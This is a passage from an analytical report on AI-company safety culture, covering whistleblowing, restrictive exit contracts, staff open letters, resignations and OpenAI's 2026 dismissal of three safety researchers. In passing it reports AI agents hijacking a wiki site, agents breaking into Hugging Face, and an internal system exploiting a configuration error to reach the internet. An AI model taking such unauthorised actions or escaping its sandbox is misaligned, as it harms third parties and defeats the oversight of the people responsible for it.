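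Managers had ordinary reasons to say no. Every team at an AI company wants more chips, and one with a guaranteed fifth of them may use them carelessly. Researchers with little computing power sometimes design better experiments, because they have to think harder about which ones they need. India TV News' *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* says that OpenAI aims to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A fifth of that would be $120 billion, and a company could honestly conclude that it had promised too much.

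OpenAI could then have announced a smaller figure. People outside the company had reason to treat the promise as evidence that it took the problem seriously. When OpenAI internally refused a request for GPUs, the team could do less, but the public's view of the team stayed the same.

Scarcity also affects which results a team can produce. Researchers who can't run experiments on the largest models will use smaller ones, and a sceptical manager can then say that their findings may not apply to the product. The researchers need more chips to answer that objection, but they have a harder time justifying the request because their evidence is weak.

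### Safety teams that keep changing

When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Several other safety teams have since closed or been restructured.

| Team | Its task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Making AI safe once it is smarter than people | Closed in May 2024, after both leaders resigned |
| AGI readiness | Preparing for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can | Broken up in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage resigned; other departments absorbed it |
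| Mission Alignment | Described as the successor to Superalignment | Disbanded by February 2026, after sixteen months |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | Disbanded in July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it |

The entry on Mission Alignment is the least certain of the four because its source, *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), is a post on a personal blog. Staff also left, and in August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of those working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had gone. This figure is one person's count and depends on whom he included.

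The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) followed the Financial Times in reporting that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that strong research leaders in each area reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. Both sides accept that different people now own different risks, but they disagree about whether people who work in separate groups and share a boss still make up a team.

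OpenAI had described much the same arrangement in April 2025, when its spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. The company still hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness, then moved him about five months later to a narrower job on AI that improves itself. His predecessor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had led the team for about eight months. A manager who approves a year-long study could easily leave the role before it is finished.

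The Next Web makes a good argument for spreading safety staff across teams. A central team may write assessments that engineers never read, while a biologist who sits with the people training the model can object on the day they choose the data. The Next Web adds that OpenAI slowed Astra in August, so somebody there could still hold back a model after the reorganisation.

The main drawback is that fewer people see all the risks together. A weakness in cybersecurity and a new ability to work unsupervised may each look manageable to the person responsible for it, even though the agents that broke into Hugging Face combined the two. A safety specialist inside a product team may also depend for promotion on a manager whose own success depends on the launch, and so may go easy on the product without being told to.

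Reporting lines above these teams have also changed. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left. The merger could give safety staff more influence over research decisions, or it could give the final say to someone who is also responsible for research progress. Frequent reorganizations make it harder for employees to know where to take a concern. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. Employees who don't know what the company promised can't easily report a broken promise.

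### What staff expect speaking up to cost

Self-censorship means withholding a finding or concern because of expected consequences, without being told to. It is hard to study because the evidence is that an employee said nothing. The employee may have been afraid, but may also have noticed nothing or judged the matter too small to mention.

A rough calculation shows how an employee might decide whether to speak up. Suppose a researcher thinks that raising a problem has a 30% chance of getting it fixed and a 5% chance of getting them fired. If nothing else matters, they should raise it when the fix is worth more to them than a sixth of what their job is worth (5 divided by 30). If a colleague's dismissal raises the feared risk to 15%, the fix has to be worth more than half as much as the job. The same is true if the risk stays at 5% but the researcher comes to believe that the chance of a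 fix is only 10%.

So managers can silence people without frightening them, by showing that objections change nothing. If the executives did tell two employees that the tests had to move fast, colleagues who heard about it would have learned that the company could keep to a launch date despite a well-founded warning. This fits the federal survey that Near and Miceli cite, in which more people cared about whether speaking up would work than about protection from retaliation.

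When several people know about a problem, a small drop in each person's willingness to report it can make it much more likely that nobody does. If twenty employees each have a 5% chance of reporting the problem, independently of the others, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each person's chance halves, that rises to about 60%. In practice, their decisions are not independent, and an employee who assumes that a colleague has already reported the problem is less likely to do so.

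Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports that the company failed to disclose the incident and confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents for weeks. This doesn't show that they censored themselves, since they may have raised it internally and the duty to tell the public lay with the company. But they spoke to Reuters anonymously, which suggests that they expected some harm from being identified.

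The October 2026 dismissals gave OpenAI's staff a new reason to worry, whether or not they were justified. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang wrote in an open letter that the company's messages about their firing had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI maintained that the three had mishandled sensitive information but said it agreed with their recommendations, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. Those recommendations included open dialogue between OpenAI's safety researchers and outside researchers.

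The three were in a dispute with OpenAI and no longer worked there, so their letter is limited evidence of what their colleagues felt. They also wrote, in the company's favour, that before the firings "we could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", which suggests there was no long-standing, general fear of speaking up. That is consistent with the report about the two employees, who were apparently free to give their warning but failed to persuade anyone.

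How much the firings deter others depends on whether staff can tell what was forbidden. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the three researchers say they acted within "the working norms of the time". Both statements could be true if everyday practice was looser than the written rules. Colleagues who had followed the same practice would then have good reason to stop talking to outside researchers, even about things the rules allow. Staff would probably censor themselves less under a strict rule that everyone understands than under a vague one. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offence. A detailed answer might embarrass one side or the other, but it would show the remaining staff what is forbidden.

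Even a count of openly expressed opinions can mislead. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. The signatures were public, so anyone could see who hadn't signed, and some employees may have signed only to avoid standing out. Transformer lists four safety and policy staff who appear not to have signed, Leike among them, and all four had left by the middle of May 2024. Their departures don't show that OpenAI punished them, because people who distrust a company's leaders are more likely to quit, as Leike did. The investigators who later examined Altman's dismissal could have asked employees for their views privately, but according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites, employees had no confidential way to share what they knew with the investigators.

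## Public dissent, resignation and contracts that restrict criticism

Employees who cannot resolve an objection inside a company can make it public. They can do so while still working there, by resigning over it, or by criticising the company after they leave.

Someone who criticises the company and stays keeps their salary, their access to its models and some chance of being consulted about the next decision. They also risk being dismissed or passed over for promotion by a manager who resents the criticism. Someone who resigns in protest gives up the salary, access and influence. Others take the protest seriously because few people would leave a well-paid job over a view they didn't hold. But an employee can't repeat this protest, and the company can usually carry on without them the next day. A critic who has left no longer faces those risks at work, though a contract may still limit what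 they can say about the company.

### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and vested equity

A confidentiality clause bars people from revealing information the company has not made public, such as the design of a model, while a non-disparagement clause bars them from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. A former employee who called a published safety report misleading would reveal no secret but could still break a non-disparagement clause.

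AI companies need confidentiality clauses to protect their trade secrets, but non-disparagement clauses are harder to justify. They are easiest to justify in a settlement where a company and an employee in a dispute agree to stop attacking each other, and the employee gets money they would not otherwise have had.

According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), news broke in May 2024 that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign extremely broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, usually by working there for a set time, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for past work. The threat was probably greatest for the longest-serving employees, who were also likely to know the most.

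Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from recent exit paperwork, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. The company also promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold point out that this did not change the law that allowed OpenAI to propose the terms, so another company could try something similar.

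They think a court might well refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can silence people anyway. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested equity and sees a 5% chance that the company would succeed in taking it if they spoke out (both figures are invented). Speaking out then has an expected cost of $100,000 before legal fees, and few people would pay that much to publish an opinion.

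These contracts also make silence hard to interpret, because the public can't tell a satisfied former employee from one who has signed such a contract. In June 2024, TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* noted that critical quotes from former OpenAI staff were appearing "after a long period of silence". The company's retreat may have encouraged them, although some had only just resigned.

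### The "Right to Warn" letter

A few weeks after the dispute over exit contracts, thirteen current and former employees with ties to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. They asked the companies to do four things:

- refrain from retaliating against employees who voice safety concerns
- support an anonymous system for alerting the public and regulators to risks
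- allow a culture of open criticism
- avoid non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements that keep employees from speaking out

The signatories argued that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

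A company can quickly remove a non-disparagement clause, and a departing employee can confirm that it is gone. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether the company has a culture of open criticism. Confidentiality agreements are hard to limit because information about a danger may also be a trade secret, as with the reported design of Astra. Bullock and Arnold, who support stronger protection, accept that a very broad right to disclose could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors.

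OpenAI replied that it agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". The statement Engadget quotes doesn't commit the company to any of the four requests.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Staff organised on a much larger scale in July 2026 with the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". A day after its release, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) later put the number at 1,386.

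The letter warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said they wanted the option to pause if necessary.

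OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki signed it. An employee who signs the same letter as the chief executive is hardly dissenting, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would defy their employer. It is also weak evidence of how many want a slowdown now or think extinction is likely. thezvi attributes the wide support partly to careful wording, which let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act. Still, more than a thousand people in the industry said publicly that the world might need to slow their own work and had no way to do so.

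### The resignations of Hitzig and Sharma

Two researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 with public explanations. Zoë Hitzig, who worked on ethics and policy at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and she called the result an "archive of human candor". Scripps News reported her argument that a business built on advertising would have an incentive to influence users in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. OpenAI had pledged to label advertisements clearly and keep advertisers away from private conversations, according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?*

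Those pledges address privacy, but Hitzig also worried about OpenAI's incentives. The company could keep every conversation secret and still design ChatGPT to keep people talking, because longer conversations have room for more advertisements.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February and published the letter he had sent to colleagues. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen at Anthropic how hard it was to act on one's values. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he did not specify why he was leaving.

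Hitzig's protest was more informative than Sharma's because she objected to a particular plan. OpenAI could respond to her objection, and outsiders can later check whether her prediction came true. Sharma's more senior position in safety work makes his unease worth noticing, but readers can't tell which actions he meant or whether Anthropic had a good explanation for them.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who backed him

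Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Coxon left before his stock options vested, and his posts on X drew more than 100 million views.

Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself beyond human abilities. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake, and that he didn't think private companies should make such a decision alone. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*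 quotes him as optimistic about agreements between American companies, though he thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

Two colleagues who led safety teams at Anthropic then supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems too capable for people to check easily, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that their rivals are less responsible. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*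 (2026), he said he stayed because he hoped his research would make the worst outcomes less likely.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that nobody can verify. But he and Marks had much less reason than a departing employee to exaggerate their employer's problems, and they expressed the same basic worry publicly under their own names. According to KSL's *Gambling with our lives*, Anthropic responded that it had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks and had built some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

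Coxon's colleagues already knew about his concerns. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, by Isaac and Conger, quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote in a group chat that "Jacob took the group chat public". Some AI workers then urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. The same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace.

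Coxon probably sped up a shift that had already begun. In October, thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* called Coxon the tipping point, and the timing fits. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that two days before Coxon's resignation, Pachocki had written that no company could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. The attack on Hugging Face had also made the danger easier to believe.

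When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October, public departures had become so common that he called his own "something of a cliché". Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches. He argued that people needed to look beyond specific rules and new laws to the industry's culture. thezvi agrees, arguing that people determined to game a set of rules can always do so.

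### Researchers' bargaining power

Coxon had an effect because the public listened to him. Some researchers may have more direct power, because their employer can't easily replace them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from 2 October, describes a small group of elite researchers with "extraordinary influence" inside the leading companies. Companies competing for the most sought-after researchers had pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

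Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California.

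OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that the company's policy positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources said executives were adapting to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they could no longer avoid. Any of these pressures might have led an executive to back the same bills. The cancelled donation is better evidence of staff influence, because researchers had objected to that particular group, although Brockman may also have decided that the money would do him little good politically. The people who credit the staff also have their own interests. Employees may enjoy thinking they changed the company's position, and the source close to the Trump administration who said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI was complaining about the result.

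By late November the limits of this influence were clearer. Infobae summarises an Axios report based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to that summary, many employees no longer believed the companies' unreleased models could be released safely, and some thought the training of new models should stop. Several feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) describes the same report as showing a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives.

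The companies had made some concessions. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen safety. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, soon after an internal system exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. That incident explains the pause better than staff pressure does. Neither company had announced that it would stop releasing models.

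A rough calculation suggests why staff might win an argument over a donation but lose one over training. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, an essay urging researchers to organise, estimates that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each. Suppose losing one costs a company $50 million, losing an ordinary employee costs $200,000, and the company gives in when the threatened departures would cost it at least as much as the concession. The figures in the table are invented, except for the size of the donation.

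| What staff ask for | Cost of agreeing | Top researchers who must be ready to leave | Ordinary employees who must be ready to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a political donation worth $25 million to the company | $25 million | 1 | 125 |
| Delay a launch by a month | $1 billion | 20 | 5,000 |
| Stop training new models for a year | $20 billion | 400 | 100,000 |

If management believes that only one in ten would actually leave, the number of people required in the last two columns is ten times as high. The table understates what a united team can do, since losing all twenty people who understand a system probably does more than twenty times as much harm as losing one. It also leaves out publicity. KSL called Coxon "relatively junior", but his resignation mattered far more than the cost of replacing him would suggest.

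Most people in the technology industry are in the position shown in the last column. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that their power has eroded, partly because of AI. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) counts nearly 400,000 tech layoffs since 2025. At Meta, more than 1,600 workers signed a petition against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI. These figures cover far more than frontier research, but AI companies also employ recruiters, lawyers and ordinary software engineers. Even specialist skills gave limited protection to the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

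In 2018, Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In April 2026, more than 600 employees asked the company's chief executive to refuse all classified military work, according to Andrias's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that Google still agreed to make its AI available to the Pentagon for "any lawful use". Google had more to lose by refusing than in 2018, because the employees' request was broader and competitors including OpenAI and SpaceX had reached similar deals. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's UK staff became the first employees of a frontier AI company to vote to unionise.

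*AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that researchers don't need a formal union, because a dozen top people who threaten to quit together will get management's attention. It suggests that groups at rival companies could also make agreements that their employers would find difficult to make. For example, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic might both refuse to build a model whose reasoning people can't monitor, so that neither company would have to fear the other building it first. Meta or DeepSeek could still build one, and the essay acknowledges that some of these agreements might be close to illegal. But Isaac and Conger report that OpenAI and Anthropic feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down, so employees might be able to make an agreement that executives can't.

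Lovely argued in May that this power was near its peak, because researchers are working to automate their own jobs. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* warns that AI could start to make them obsolete as soon as 2027.

### Staying or leaving

Even people who agree about the danger disagree about whether a worried researcher should resign or use their influence from inside. Someone who stays to have influence has to believe that the company would carry on without them, that a replacement would care less about safety, and that managers or colleagues will listen. They also have to trust that years of good pay and working among people who see things differently won't distort their judgement.

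The company would certainly continue without almost any one employee, but how much it matters who replaces them depends on the job. If Hubinger left Anthropic, someone less worried about the risk might take over its alignment research. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, and a less worried replacement would probably have done much the same work. Hubinger's decision to stay and Coxon's decision to leave may therefore both be sensible, even if they agree about the risk.

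In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore (2025), an advocate of pausing AI development, calls people who expect to change a company from inside deluded and tells them to quit. Her view goes too far if researchers did help to stop Brockman's donation, though she could reply that cancelling a donation doesn't make a model any safer. Her warning about corruption is difficult to answer, because people whose standards slip gradually may not notice. An employee could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave and giving the list to a friend outside the industry.

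The writer Scott Alexander makes a broader case against calling on everyone to quit. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a summary by thezvi, who opposes his view, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. In this account, he argues that without a pause, survival depends heavily on having people inside the companies who take the danger seriously, so a campaign that persuades them to leave makes things worse.

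Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and that things go well 90% of the time with a pause and 50% of the time without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 54%. If a campaign of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 15% but lowers the chance of success without one to 45%, the overall chance falls to about 52%. If the chance of success without a pause is only 10% to begin with, and the campaign lowers it to 9%, the overall chance rises from 18% to about 21%. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who consider the situation nearly hopeless without a pause are more likely to favour quitting.

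thezvi replies that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that resigning publicly "obviously works". Coxon is good evidence that it can work. But Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, observes that many people leave the industry for similar reasons without any news coverage, so one famous success says little about what the next resignation will achieve.

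A researcher can also threaten to resign unless management agrees to a specific demand, as *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that loud objections from staff and occasional public departures both work, partly because companies fear losing the talent they need. If so, departures also help the remaining staff, because managers who have lost people over an issue have more reason to take the next complaint seriously.

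### Who speaks publicly

Public resignations and anonymous interviews cannot show how many employees share a concern. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are alarmed, and 10% of them speak publicly, compared with 1% of everyone else. The public then hears from 30 alarmed employees and 7 others, so 81% of the speakers are alarmed, although only 30% of the staff are. If a non-disparagement clause silenced all but one of the 30, only one of the eight remaining speakers would be alarmed, and the same workforce would seem mostly content.

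Marks wrote that, in general, more senior employees are more concerned. He is well placed to notice, but he works on safety and probably talks most to people who share his interests. The members of the group chat that The New York Times saw had chosen to join it, and Axios' sources had agreed to talk to a reporter. An anonymous survey sent to every employee by someone outside the company, with the response rate published, would be better evidence than any of these.

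## Retaliation and the enforcement of confidentiality

Retaliation is a penalty that an employer imposes because someone raised a concern. The penalty may be dismissal, a worse job, or the loss of access to a model. Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so most disputes are about pretext, a stated reason that is not the real one. A pretext can be true. For example, an engineer may have taken files home, but if the company punishes no one else for doing so, the files are probably not why he lost his job.

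### Why secrets make retaliation hard to prove

An employee who warns an outsider about a model usually has to describe it, and if the description is confidential, the warning itself is a breach. If the company won't say what confidential information the employee disclosed, because that would reveal it again, outsiders can't check whether the employee disclosed any.

Leak investigators also have an honest reason to start with critics, since the people most likely to have told a reporter about a dangerous design are those who knew about it and were worried. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 employees are known critics, and that 30% of both critics and non-critics break a rule about messaging apps. Investigators check the phones of all 50 critics and of 50 other employees. They catch 15 people in each group, which is 30% of the critics but less than 2% of the 950 non-critics. Critics are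 about 19 times as likely to be punished, even though the company treats everyone it catches the same way.

Many American whistleblower laws use a two-step test when an employer may have had more than one reason for penalizing a whistleblower. The employee must first show that their report probably contributed to the penalty, though it need not have been the main reason. The employer must then show that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. Under California's general whistleblower law, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act for listed companies, the employer needs "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the employee has to meet. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't also have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. The case concerned a research strategist who said the bank had dismissed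 him for complaining that traders were pressing him to skew his research. These rules help only employees whose reports the law protects.

Few managers write down that they are punishing a critic, so courts rely on indirect evidence. A penalty soon after a report suggests a connection, but only weakly if the employee raises concerns every week. Reasons a manager wrote down before the dispute are more credible than reasons the company's lawyers drafted later. An explanation that keeps changing is suspicious, although the company may have learned more. The best evidence is usually how the company treated other employees who did the same thing, but the company holds the records of how it treated them.

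### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had all worked on subjects where the company was under pressure. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led an influential 2025 paper on why companies should keep models' chains of thought readable. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team who, according to the researchers' letter, coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development until safety work catches up.

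OpenAI began its leak inquiry within weeks of the 1 September article about the design of Astra. The Wall Street Journal reports that security staff questioned the three researchers "among others". Balesni said the staff named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. The staff examined the phones and found that some of the chats were set to delete themselves. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. News of the dismissals broke on 1 October.

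Balesni and Korbak both had work-related reasons to talk to Greenblatt. Over the summer, Greenblatt had drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that let models reason at length without writing their reasoning down. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Balesni says he later sent Greenblatt a similar proposal by OpenAI staff, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside inquiry and used Slack and Signal to reach Greenblatt.

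| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations and used disappearing messages | He had permission and shared no secrets | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the sole reason |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
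| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | The company had no problem with the access itself |

All three say they never received a written explanation and never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak also says a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

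OpenAI said on 1 October that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. It told NPR, KJZZ's source, that each had violated its policies more than once. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had found "a pattern of misconduct". In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, but did not describe the breach. It added that it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

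### The two letters and OpenAI's response

The researchers posted a four-page letter to board members and safety committees on 8 October. Engadget quotes their claim that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If that is right, those board members and top executives could confirm it. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promises on outside auditors and readable reasoning. According to thezvi, they also wanted it to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

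A research leader had told staff the day before that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it.

Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* takes its title from Greg Casar's reaction to the first news report, when OpenAI had not named the researchers or said what they had shared. The House Democrats' letter of 29 October, which he led, was more careful and referred to "apparent whistleblowers". According to Constantin, it contained 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

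An answer to the question about other dismissals could provide evidence of how OpenAI treats comparable staff, but members of Congress can't force a company to answer a letter without a subpoena, which usually comes from a committee. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by late November, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that he blamed an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed before safety. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem every major AI company has. The claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, so the court may never consider the dismissals. But if the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could ask for records of how OpenAI responded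 to employees' warnings. They already accuse the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

The same day, OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors, which introduced a new rule on contact with staff. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule is clearer than the norms Korbak says he followed, so it meets part of the letter's request. However, an employee worried about management can't use this route without management finding out.

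### Which account the facts support

The timing fits both accounts. thezvi quotes Balesni as later recalling that, in the week he left, he asked colleagues why outside auditors still had to negotiate for access that Altman had publicly promised. But the leak inquiry had also just examined Balesni's phone. All three raised concerns so regularly that almost any date OpenAI chose would have come soon after one.

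OpenAI's best evidence against the charge of retaliation is how much criticism it had tolerated. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The researchers say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July petition on pacing, and there is no sign that the company punished the other signatories. So the three probably didn't lose their jobs for criticism alone. But Balesni and Korbak also say that OpenAI punished them for working with outsiders, something few of the other signatories did.

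The lack of written reasons counts somewhat against OpenAI. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, which explains why it won't publish its findings, but not why it hasn't sent them to the people concerned. Balesni publicly invited it to send them and predicted that it would not, because the dismissals were "pretextual". Still, lawyers often advise employers to put as little as possible in writing, so a company with good reasons for the dismissals might also not write them down.

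OpenAI has consistently given the mishandling of sensitive information as its general explanation, but it has been less consistent about the details. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety cited Korbak's communication with METR as the reason, but OpenAI did not make that connection when it spoke to Fortune. Its statement to NPR may reconcile the two accounts, because misconduct that "went beyond" work with an evaluator could include that work. In Wang's case, OpenAI first accused the group of breaking rules on "accessing and handling" information, but a spokeswoman later said the access itself was not a problem. If Wang's account is complete, she made the kind of good-faith mistake that OpenAI says it forgives. But OpenAI may believe that she opened the emails deliberately or did something else she has not mentioned.

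The disappearing messages deleted what might have been the best record of what the researchers told Greenblatt, so OpenAI can't use it to check their denials and the researchers can't use it to clear themselves. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation if someone steals the phone. Still, a company could reasonably stop trusting someone with its most valuable secrets in this situation, even without proof of a leak. It would then need to treat other staff who deleted messages to outsiders in the same way.

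The most important missing fact is what the undisclosed "breach of trust" was. If one of the researchers sent Greenblatt the design of Astra, OpenAI could probably show that it would have dismissed anyone for that. If the breach was only the use of Signal and some opened emails, whether OpenAI could show this would depend on what happened to the "others" whom security staff questioned. A lawyer acceptable to both sides could read the findings and say publicly which it was without revealing a secret. OpenAI could also have had good grounds to dismiss one researcher and not another.

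I don't think either side could win on the public evidence alone. The researchers would struggle to prove that their safety work contributed to the dismissals, though Korbak and Balesni might succeed if a court believed their accounts of the exit meetings. If they did, OpenAI could not prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, because it has published none of its evidence.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

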